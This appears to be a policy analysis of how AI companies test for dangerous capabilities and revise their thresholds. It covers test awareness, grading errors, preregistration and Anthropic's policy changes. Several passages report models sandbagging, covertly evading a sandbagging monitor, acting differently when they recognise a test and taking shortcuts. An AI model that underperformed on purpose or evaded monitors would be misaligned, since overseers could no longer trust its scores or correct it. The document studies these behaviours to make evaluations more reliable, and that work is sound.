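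Recognizing a test changes how models behave. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they added such reasoning. But Anthropic has seen only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though it mentions being tested much more than earlier models did.

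This evidence is all about behaviour, and we can infer little from it about scores on dangerous-capability tests. A model that knows it is taking a hacking test might try less hard. It might also recognise the benchmark and look up the answers, which would raise its score. Evaluators therefore have to find out whether recognising the test raised or lowered a model's score before they can correct it.

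OpenAI's coding simulation suggests a way to check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of a test. Awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour. Evaluators could check capability scores in a similar way, by comparing runs of the same task with and without signs that the model recognised the test. If the scores differ, the best repair is to make the test more realistic. OpenAI did this by starting from real conversations with its employees, but realistic examples of someone planning a biological attack are much harder to collect.

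### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The best evidence of how much it could change a dangerous-capability score comes from an experiment in which OpenAI told its models to sandbag. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a company had set its threshold between those figures, the models could have stayed below it by sandbagging.

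OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection. A monitor built to spot sandbagging in their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but there is some evidence that models consider it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a score would be penalised. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. Williams is well placed to notice, but this is one person's suspicion, and nobody has published a measurement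 of how often it happens.

According to the notes in *Sandbagging*, Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each of 1,000 test transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes. More than half of the transcripts came from a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals are common on biology questions and can look like underperformance. The check is sensible, but a model that hid its intentions well would presumably get a low grade.

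Evaluators can also check whether a model solves hard tasks but fails easier ones of the same kind, or does worse than its own earlier checkpoints. Either pattern warrants a closer look, but neither proves sandbagging, since training can damage a skill by accident.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, can lower a model's score but can't raise it, so we don't need to know Astra's motives to trust the finding that it reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Its low scores on the Critical tests in biology are less reliable. One test involves predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, and Astra scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. A version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, so refusals probably don't explain the low score. But the comparison doesn't rule out sandbagging, because that version could have done it too.

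### Correcting errors in both directions

The logs of failed runs deserve as much attention as those of successful ones. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts, it found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can make a capable model look weak. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in one set of software tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low, and that an overly strict grader on another benchmark made Claude Opus 4.5's result 17% too low. They also examined a customer service test themselves and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had understated the best agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

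Correcting only one kind of error can change a verdict. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and a company has to strengthen its safeguards if a model passes 60% of them. The model passes 30, which is exactly enough. Reviewers then find that it used a shortcut in 6 of its passes, and that 8 of its failures came from refusals or a broken tool. If they count the 6 shortcut passes as failures but leave the 8 failures alone, the score falls to 48% and the company no longer has to act, even though the model might reach 60% again if those 8 tasks were rerun with the problems fixed.

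If the company corrects only the passes, the score falls to 24 out of 50, or 48%, and the company avoids the expense. But nobody knows how the model would have done in a fair test on the 14 tasks where it took a shortcut. It might have solved them all, so its real score could be anywhere from 24 to 38, or 48% to 76%. The evaluators should repair all 14 tasks and run them again, and until then they should report the whole range.

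### When to retire a test

OpenAI's system card for Astra has some good examples of how to retire a test. The company dropped two older cyber tests because they were saturated. It also dropped a biology test that used another AI's predictions to grade the DNA sequences a model designed, because a model could improve its score by copying that AI's mistakes. It published Astra's results on this test and on the protein test with the leaky label one last time, and explained the flaws in both tests. Astra scored far below the threshold on both, and OpenAI says it started working on replacements before it began testing Astra, so there is little reason to suspect that it dropped them to get a better verdict.

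The table below lists checks for evaluators to run in every round. The percentages are suggestions, and a small test may need looser ones. Evaluators can often repair and reuse a test that fails a check, but they should retire it if they get the result in the last column.

| Check | Error it can reveal | Result that retires the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the best model's score with refusals counted as successes | Saturation, which hides differences between models | The score is above 90%, and average success rates and costs no longer separate the models either |
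| Run the model on new tasks of similar difficulty | Contamination, which usually overstates capability | The model does at least 10 points worse on the new tasks, and a model that has seen neither set does equally well on both |
| Review the logs of successful runs with an AI judge, and have people check a sample | Shortcuts, which overstate capability | More than 5% of successes still use a shortcut after repairs |
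| Submit an empty answer and a known correct one to the grader | Grading faults, which can move the score either way | The evaluators can't fix the grader, or can't regrade the earlier runs they need for comparison |
| Have a person or a script solve every task in the model's environment | Impossible tasks, which understate capability | Too few solvable tasks remain to cover the original claim |
| Review the logs of failed runs for refusals and broken tools | Failures that understate capability | After reruns, the range of possible scores still includes the threshold |
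| Compare runs of the same task with and without signs that the model recognised the test | Changes in effort or behaviour, which can move the score either way | The scores differ by more than 10 points, and more realistic versions of the tasks don't close the gap |
| Compare results with earlier checkpoints and with harder tasks of the same kind | Underperformance, which understates capability | Unexplained failures persist; the evaluators stop using low scores to clear a model, though high scores still count |

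## Fixing the decision rules in advance while leaving room to change

When a company retires a test, its staff must choose a replacement. They may already have tried the model on several candidates and so know which one makes the model look safest.

### The trouble with choosing afterwards

Suppose a model is dangerous, but any one test suite has a 20% chance of missing this. An evaluator who names a suite in advance will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. Another evaluator runs five suites and is free to report the most reassuring one. If the suites err independently, all five catch the danger only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, so this evaluator clears the dangerous model with probability

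1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Real suites aren't independent. Evaluators often use the same scaffold for all of them, and a model that refuses one suite's questions will probably refuse another's. Suppose that all five suites give the same result a fraction *r* of the time and otherwise err independently. Then *r* is also the correlation between any two suites, and the chance of clearing the model is 0.2*r* + 0.67(1 − *r*).

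| Correlation between suites | Cleared by one suite named in advance | Cleared by the most reassuring of five | Cleared only if all five are reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between suites limits the harm from choosing among them, but it also makes the extra suites less useful. The last column shows how well the same five suites could perform if the evaluator had promised to act on any alarm. Such a promise would also lead to more false alarms. If each suite wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of five independent suites will flag it 41% of the time.

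Published results differ enough between tests that the choice of test matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' overall accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, it raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. On one virology benchmark, people without AI did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. Anyone who published only the virology result could have reported that AI didn't help.

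The format of a single test can have the same effect. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one right answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later asked them to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format hid a real improvement, but OpenAI probably chose it innocently, because SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote its report.

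Evaluators also choose between prompts, scaffolds and ways of grading. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried. Readers should trust a result from the best of fifteen prompts less than a result from the only prompt tried, though trying fifteen isn't misconduct.

### Preregistration

Researchers in psychology and medicine deal with this problem by preregistering their studies. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, the essentials are specifying the design and analysis, posting the plan publicly before seeing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. People easily forget the last step, but preregistration doesn't help an evaluator who registers five suites and reports only one.

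Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers publish. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research on an early form of registration in parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic powers. Registered reports had fewer statistically significant results than ordinary articles. Most scientists doubt that these powers exist, so the additional significant results in ordinary articles were probably false positives. Registration may not be the only reason for the difference, since researchers who volunteer to register may also be more careful in other ways.

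AI researchers can make a plan very hard to change without anyone noticing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its criteria before data collection began, in a system that records every edit. Its software also checked after each query that the answer had come from the exact model version in the plan, and stopped if it hadn't.

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help much if the researchers have already tried it on the model in question. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers developed their method on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and promised to run it on models that didn't exist yet. They specified which future models would count, and six qualified. A company could likewise fix its rules for the next model before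 training starts. It would need to define "the next model" broadly so that it couldn't escape the rules by renaming the model.

Registration is less common in dangerous-capability testing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard under which companies say what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand with the public or a credible third party. In their invented example, a company raises a model's risk level if it meets three of five conditions:

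- it beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points
- testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time
- it greatly increases the threat in at least four internal scenarios
- most of an expert panel want stronger protections

If each condition independently catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, this rule misses such a model only about 6% of the time. But the rule gives every condition the same weight, so a 30-point improvement in a good laboratory trial wouldn't be enough by itself, although it is much stronger evidence than two benchmark scores. Registering a rule can stop a company from abandoning it, but doesn't correct flaws in the rule.

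Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with this standard. They found that none specified what concrete results would have reversed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine into a different verdict.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers at Amazon propose fixing the threshold before running an uplift study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They define in advance who counts as a non-expert and which attacks to include. They also separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one, so nobody can later combine the two to hide a worrying result.

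The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the best example of this discipline in an actual dangerous-capability evaluation. They kept their main outcome separate from their later, unplanned analysis, so readers can tell which outcome the trial was designed to measure. Registering the plan before building the test, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends, would be better still, because evaluators can also influence the result by choosing which tasks to leave out.

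### Trials that change as they run

A rigid plan can keep evaluators from using what they learn along the way. Some drug researchers address the same problem with adaptive trials, in which they change the design partway through according to rules they wrote at the start. For example, they may test two doses and drop the worse one, or stop early if the drug is clearly working.

The US Food and Drug Administration wrote the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) with other countries' regulators and the drug industry. It covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial, and even these need special statistical methods. If researchers adjust the number of patients after seeing the drug's apparent effect and then analyse the results in the ordinary way, they can more than double the chance of approving a useless drug.

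The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a dangerous task, and evaluators clear any model that fails ten times in a row. They will wrongly clear this one 35% of the time. If they respond to any success by finding a fault in the setup and restarting the test once, the figure rises to 58%. If they instead plan to continue to 30 attempts whenever the first ten fail, and clear the model only if all 30 fail, it falls to 4%. Extra testing raised the error rate in one case and lowered it in the other because the evaluators had different rules for when to test more.

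Stopping early can also distort the estimate. If the evaluators stop at the first success and it happens on the second attempt, the model appears to succeed half the time. They should act on the alarm immediately but finish all 30 attempts before they report a success rate. The FDA similarly warns that picking the treatment with the largest early effect overstates that effect on average. Evaluators who choose the best of several scaffolds have the same problem unless they retest that scaffold on separate tasks.

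In drug trials, an independent committee usually reviews the early results so that the people running the trial don't have to. An AI evaluator who knows that a model is just below the threshold may be less willing to try another scaffold. A company could withhold interim scores from its elicitation team, as long as someone with authority over security sees them and can act immediately.

Drug trials also allow for judgement. Researchers can set a rule in advance for stopping a trial that looks hopeless, but the FDA recommends treating that rule as a guideline, because continuing anyway doesn't raise the chance of approving a useless drug. AI evaluators could similarly be free to treat a model as more dangerous than their rule requires, but not as less dangerous.

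Planning changes in advance takes work. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that European drug companies and industry groups complained about having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. Their complaint is fair if the fixed design is also poor. But every planned change gives researchers another chance to make a mistake, so the FDA recommends keeping these changes few and simple.

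### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical devices that use AI are a closer match. A manufacturer may want to retrain its scan-reading software whenever it collects new scans, but asking the FDA to review every version would be slow. Instead, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

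The FDA explains what these plans should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025). The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, describes how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks separately and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria beforehand. If a change fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change, though it may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

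Manufacturers should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If each version is allowed to be 2 percentage points less accurate than the one before, the device could be 20 points less accurate after ten updates, even though every update passed.

The manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself, and the FDA recommends that it show its edits where feasible. If the manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing devices.

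Evaluators could treat a test suite much as the FDA treats a device. The claim about who could do what harm would correspond to the device's intended use, and new tasks would correspond to planned changes. The acceptance criterion could be that the suite correctly classifies models whose abilities evaluators already know. For example, they should adopt a revised cyber suite only if it puts GPT-6 Astra above the threshold and a much weaker old model below it.

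The comparison with medical devices is limited because the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, while an AI company often approves its own. A device also has a fairly settled purpose, but people keep finding new uses for a general AI model, so evaluators will have to make unplanned changes more often than device manufacturers do.

### A fixed core and an adaptable layer

Preregistration, adaptive trials and change control plans suggest that evaluators should keep a small core of rules fixed while testing a model, and leave themselves free to change how they measure it. This is how that might look for the claim that a criminal gang could use a model to attack a hospital.

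| Part of the rules | Hospital example | When the company can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (core) | The gang locks the patient records and the hospital cancels operations for a week | Between models, after public notice and outside review |
| Threshold (core) | The model can lock the records in at least half of its attempts, without human help, if no security team is watching | Between models, after public notice and outside review |
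| Burden of proof (core) | The company strengthens its safeguards unless testing rules this out | Between models, after public notice and outside review |
| Tasks | Five simulated hospital networks | Before a round of testing, if the new tasks pass the acceptance criteria |
| Scaffold | The best one found on separate practice tasks | Whenever the evaluators find a better one |
| Budget | At least 100 million tokens per attempt | Upwards at any time; downwards only before a round, with evidence that scores don't fall |

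The passing score doesn't fit neatly into either layer because it depends on the tasks and the number of attempts. Evaluators should derive it from the core before each round. If they have changed the tasks, they can use a bridge study to find the score on the new tasks that is equivalent to the old passing score.

Every change needs a dated record of the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and what the people who made the change knew about the model's results. The record should be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "On May 4 we replaced network 3 because its answers had appeared online; nobody had yet tested the new model on it," rather than "Improved the tasks."

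For at least one round after a change, the company should report the verdict under both the old and the new rules. This takes little extra work if only the grading or the passing score has changed, because the company can analyse the same runs twice, but new tasks require extra runs. If the company can no longer use the old test, perhaps because the tasks have leaked, it should say so and explain whether the problem would have raised or lowered the score. When the two verdicts differ, the more cautious one should apply until outsiders have reviewed the change.

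A stricter rule can start immediately, but a looser one should apply only to models that the company hasn't started training. The company then can't relax a rule to help a current model pass. However, companies may hesitate to adopt strict rules that they can't quickly undo. They could avoid this problem by setting an expiry date when they introduce an experimental rule.

### When the evidence is unclear

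Two companies with the same threshold could get the same result on the same test and still make opposite decisions. One might strengthen its safeguards only if testing shows that the model is over the threshold, while the other might do so unless testing rules that out.

The threshold in the hospital example is a success rate of 50%. If each company makes ten attempts and wants 95% confidence, the first will act only if the model succeeds at least 9 times, while the second will act if it succeeds at least twice. They disagree if the model succeeds 2 to 8 times. With 100 attempts, they disagree only if it succeeds 42 to 58 times.

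The burden of proof affects how much testing a company wants to do. If someone has to show that a model is dangerous, the company can avoid acting by running a small test. If the company has to rule danger out, a small test will almost never be enough, so the company has a reason to run a bigger one. Neither rule prevents a company from getting low scores with a poor scaffold, so both need a minimum standard of elicitation.

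The Amazon framework's test is whether access to a model improves attack plans by a statistically significant amount, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates the risk, because its results were compatible with anything from a large fall in novices' success to a 2.6-fold rise. If a company's threshold were a doubling, the trial would neither have shown that the model was over the threshold nor ruled it out. If the threshold were a tripling, the model would have passed whether the rule required evidence that it was over the threshold or evidence that it was under.

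The first rule makes a company more likely to release a dangerous model without adequate protection, which could kill thousands of people. The second makes it more likely to restrict a harmless model, which can delay useful products, cost a lot of money, and stop doctors and security teams from getting help they need. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that registering the rules in advance makes this trade-off explicit.

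A rough calculation can help with the choice. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the threshold, *B* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

*p* × *B* > *C*

Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and safeguards would make one 2 percentage points less likely if the model is dangerous. Then *B*, the expected damage prevented if the model is dangerous, is $4 billion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion are worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 25%. Monitoring that gives the same protection for $100 million is worthwhile above 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain, but the calculation suggests using cheap protections whenever a company can't rule out danger, and asking for more evidence before using the most expensive ones. For a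 catastrophe much larger than $200 billion, even expensive protections would be worthwhile at a low probability.

OpenAI did something like this when it paused some work on Astra before it had established that the model was Critical.

A company shouldn't make this calculation alone after seeing the results. It bears most of the losses from a delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack, so its own estimate will tend to favour release. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof in the fixed core.

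### Telling a fair revision from goalpost moving

An outsider judging a revision to a decision rule needs to know when the company made it, which way it moved the result, whether the reason for it would have been good before the results were known, and what the result would have been under the old rule.

Suppose the company testing the hospital attack promised to strengthen its safeguards if the model succeeded in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The model succeeds in 6, but two of those attempts used a weak password that the evaluators had left on a server by mistake. The company now wants to count these two as failures, which would lower the score to 4.

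The reason is good, since any evaluator would want to remove an accidental weakness. But the company noticed the weakness after seeing the result, the change favours the company, and the original result meant it had to act. It should therefore fix the server and repeat those attempts, with the safeguards in place until it has the new result. The company had also counted a crashed attempt as a failure. If it had looked as hard for errors that lowered the score as for errors that raised it, it would have repeated that attempt too, and a success would have brought the total back to 5.

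The company's reason is the hardest part to judge, because companies can almost always find a plausible one. It helps to check whether the company has applied the same reason to results it liked. If it ignored weak passwords in tests that cleared its models, it can't fairly object to one now. A reason that appears in the original plan or an earlier change record is more convincing than a new one.

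Whether it is fair to change a decision rule depends more on what the people changing it know than on when they change it. Hong and colleagues could fairly lower their bar for success after the laboratory work had ended, because they didn't yet know which participants had used AI. People evaluating AI models can do the same by having someone who hasn't seen any scores decide which tasks are faulty.

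A long series of revisions can reveal a bias that no single revision would. If each revision were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that at least nine of ten revisions would help it would be about 1%. The company should have to explain such a pattern, though the explanation may be innocent, since several revisions may have the same cause.

If the verdict is the same under the old and new rules, the dispute over the change is much less urgent. A company could still make a suspicious change that doesn't affect the current model, but outsiders would have time to object before it affected the next one.

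### Rules that go out of date

Critics of precise rules worry that they will soon be obsolete. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, because nobody yet knows how much weight each test deserves. They suggest that companies publish the results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than expected, without promising to act on them automatically. This would improve on the reports they studied, because a company would have to explain itself if it saw those results and did nothing. But a company under pressure can find an explanation. It would be safer to make the rule binding when it calls for more caution and leave judgement for cases it doesn't cover.

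The fixed core can also become obsolete. A threshold about attacks on unmonitored networks will matter less if every hospital installs an AI system to monitor for intruders. Each part of the core should therefore have a review date, and the old version should stay in force until the company replaces it. Otherwise, the company could drop an inconvenient threshold by missing the review date.

Precise rules also make an evaluation easier to game. A company that knows the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the core rules and keeping the tasks secret, with a dated copy held by a third party. Drug researchers similarly sometimes put the details of an adaptation rule in a confidential document so that people running the trial can't work out the early results. Vague rules don't prevent gaming, because a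 company can reinterpret them without retraining its model.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration isn't necessary for valid statistical inference and can even do harm. An analysis chosen after seeing the data can still be the right one. But most people who rely on these evaluations are outsiders, who can't easily tell whether the evaluator chose the right analysis or tried twenty and kept the most convenient.

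In response to fears that preregistration stifles new ideas, Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018) argue in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science* that research alternates between inventing ideas and checking them, and that each makes the other more effective. An evaluator who finds something strange while exploring a model can preregister a test of it on new tasks. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), 299 of the 355 researchers had tried preregistration, and most of the experiences and expectations they described were positive. The survey's subtitle is "better science but more work", and a company may struggle to fit that extra work in before a release date.

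No plan will cover everything. If a model does something the rules don't mention, the company should apply the most cautious reasonable reading of the rules, record why, and write a rule for that case before testing the next model.

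## How companies have revised their thresholds

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. OpenAI has replaced its Preparedness Framework once and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Both companies call these policies living documents, so the changes alone prove nothing. The important questions are what the company knew when it made each change and whether the change let it avoid an unwelcome finding.

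### Anthropic's first rewrite

In 2023, Anthropic wrote many details of its testing into its policy. It named placeholder tasks for measuring how well a model could act on its own, promised to test every three months, and set how much computing to use for elicitation. Its tests had to leave a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. A model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically need stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

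Anthropic replaced most of this in October 2024 and restructured the policy again in 2026.

| | 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A threshold that triggers ASL-3 safeguards | A checkpoint that triggers more testing and faster preparation | No separate threshold, but a category for models that could plausibly commit sabotage |
| AI research | No threshold | A threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | A threshold for models that could replace all the company's researchers, or for a doubling of the pace of progress |
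| How the company decides | Tests named in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | The company's own determination, explained in its reports |

Anthropic explains its 2024 changes in the policy's changelog. It no longer believed that the autonomy it had first described would require ASL-3. It also said that tests named in advance might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Testing every three months had taken time that staff could have spent improving their methods, so the company extended the interval to six months.

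Anthropic also published a review of how well it had followed the old policy. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late and replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed at most minimal risk.

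Anthropic relaxed or removed the rule it had missed in three of the four shortfalls. Although these changes look bad, the longer testing interval probably wasn't meant to excuse the missed deadline, because Anthropic was only three days late and extended the interval from three months to six. Its concern about rushed tests would also have been reasonable before it had tested any model. The buffer was a different problem, because Anthropic had promised it without knowing how to estimate it reliably. It could have kept that promise and reported each failure, which would have put pressure on it to learn how.

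Outsiders lost more than these reasons suggest. Anyone with the results can check whether a model passed a named set of tasks, but it's much harder to check whether a company was right to be convinced by its own argument. In exchange, Anthropic took on the burden of proof. It also added the threshold for AI research.

In 2024, Anthropic made it much easier to set aside its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog for that version of its policy omits this change and describes the commitment as maintained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the history of the footnote involved, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of its competitors. In 2023, the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.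 From 2024, it covered any rival that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds, or about to, without equivalent protections.

### Two promises eased before they came due

Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. In the weeks before that, it relaxed two commitments that would have applied.

On March 31, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, for example defining its ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision also added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

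On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers the theft of a model's weights. The standard had previously required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat it was concerned about came from large numbers of people getting past a model's refusals, which doesn't require theft.

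The argument is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible a year earlier, and Anthropic made the change in the month when the standard became a burden. Anthropic didn't say in the changelog whether its security would have met the old wording, which one more sentence could have settled. If it would have, the revision was a harmless clarification; if not, Anthropic changed the standard so that it could pass, which even a good argument wouldn't entirely excuse. Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one comes closest to changing a standard to avoid failing it.

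### The 2026 restructuring

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its threshold for AI research, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals.

On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. On February 24, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. The new threshold for AI research was close to the next higher one in the previous version, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

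Version 3.0 also removed the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The company now divides safeguards into those it will put in place whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry needs. The second group includes security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic no longer promises such security unless its competitors do something similar or it has a clear lead.

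Anthropic gave three reasons for the restructuring:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one didn't persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- It might be impossible for one company to meet the highest requirements. RAND, an American research organisation, describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

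The company also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund, summarising Anthropic's case, describe another problem with the old rules. Reaching a higher threshold could mean very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. This is a good reason to change the policy, and also to look carefully at the verdicts Anthropic reached under the old one, including that on Opus 4.6.

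By the strict definition, version 3.0 wasn't goalpost moving. Anthropic had already announced its verdict on Opus 4.6 under the old rule, and the new rule didn't change it. An early form of the argument about competitors had also already appeared in the footnote in 2023. But the next model might well have crossed the old threshold, and Anthropic removed that threshold before anyone could check whether it did.

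Some of the changes came with no explanation. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, along with a reference to cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. They suggest the company may have decided that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than two months later, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network. Because Anthropic gave no reason for the removals, outsiders can't check whether that result should have changed its mind.

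### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic published four more versions by July.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect on the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Complete rewrite | Looser on safeguards and pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than the other reading |
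| 3.2 | April 29 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Not stated |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff must see unredacted reports; the company must disclose when it redacts them | Mostly looser |

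Anthropic's list of versions includes redlines (copies with every change marked) for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, where the changes were largest. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would also have shown what changed.

Anthropic says it revised the weapons threshold in version 3.3 to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now describes a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Readers can compare the old and new wording, but a redline can't explain the change. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog whether it expects models to reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one, or whether any current model would be judged differently.

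The AI research threshold changed most often. In April, Anthropic said the February wording could mean either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity. It chose the first meaning, which is harder to reach because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

In July, Anthropic addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been. Under version 3.4, this doesn't count, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That distinction makes sense, and a company in this position could still reach the threshold by the other route, if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers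 at no more than about five times the cost.

The baseline moved too. In February, it was the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. By July, it was the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and progress also had to be twice what the company would otherwise expect. This may matter more than either clarification. Epoch AI found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. A rough comparison with the pace before April 2024 is therefore

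lowest estimate: 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times as fast

highest estimate: 2 × 3 = 6 times as fast

Even the lowest estimate is more than double the old pace, so on speed alone Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold under the February baseline. Under the later baseline, the answer depends on the true value within METR's interval. The new baseline is defensible because the jump in 2024 probably had little to do with AI doing research, and a threshold for automated research shouldn't be triggered by other causes. But the change made the threshold much harder to reach, and Anthropic didn't publish its conclusion under both baselines when it made the change. This calculation can't show what that conclusion would have been, because the threshold concerns what AI has caused as well as how fast progress is.

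Both of Anthropic's clarifications made the threshold's test for acceleration harder to meet, at a time when progress was speeding up. The company may have made each revision in good faith after finding a flaw in the wording, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Goals the company grades itself on

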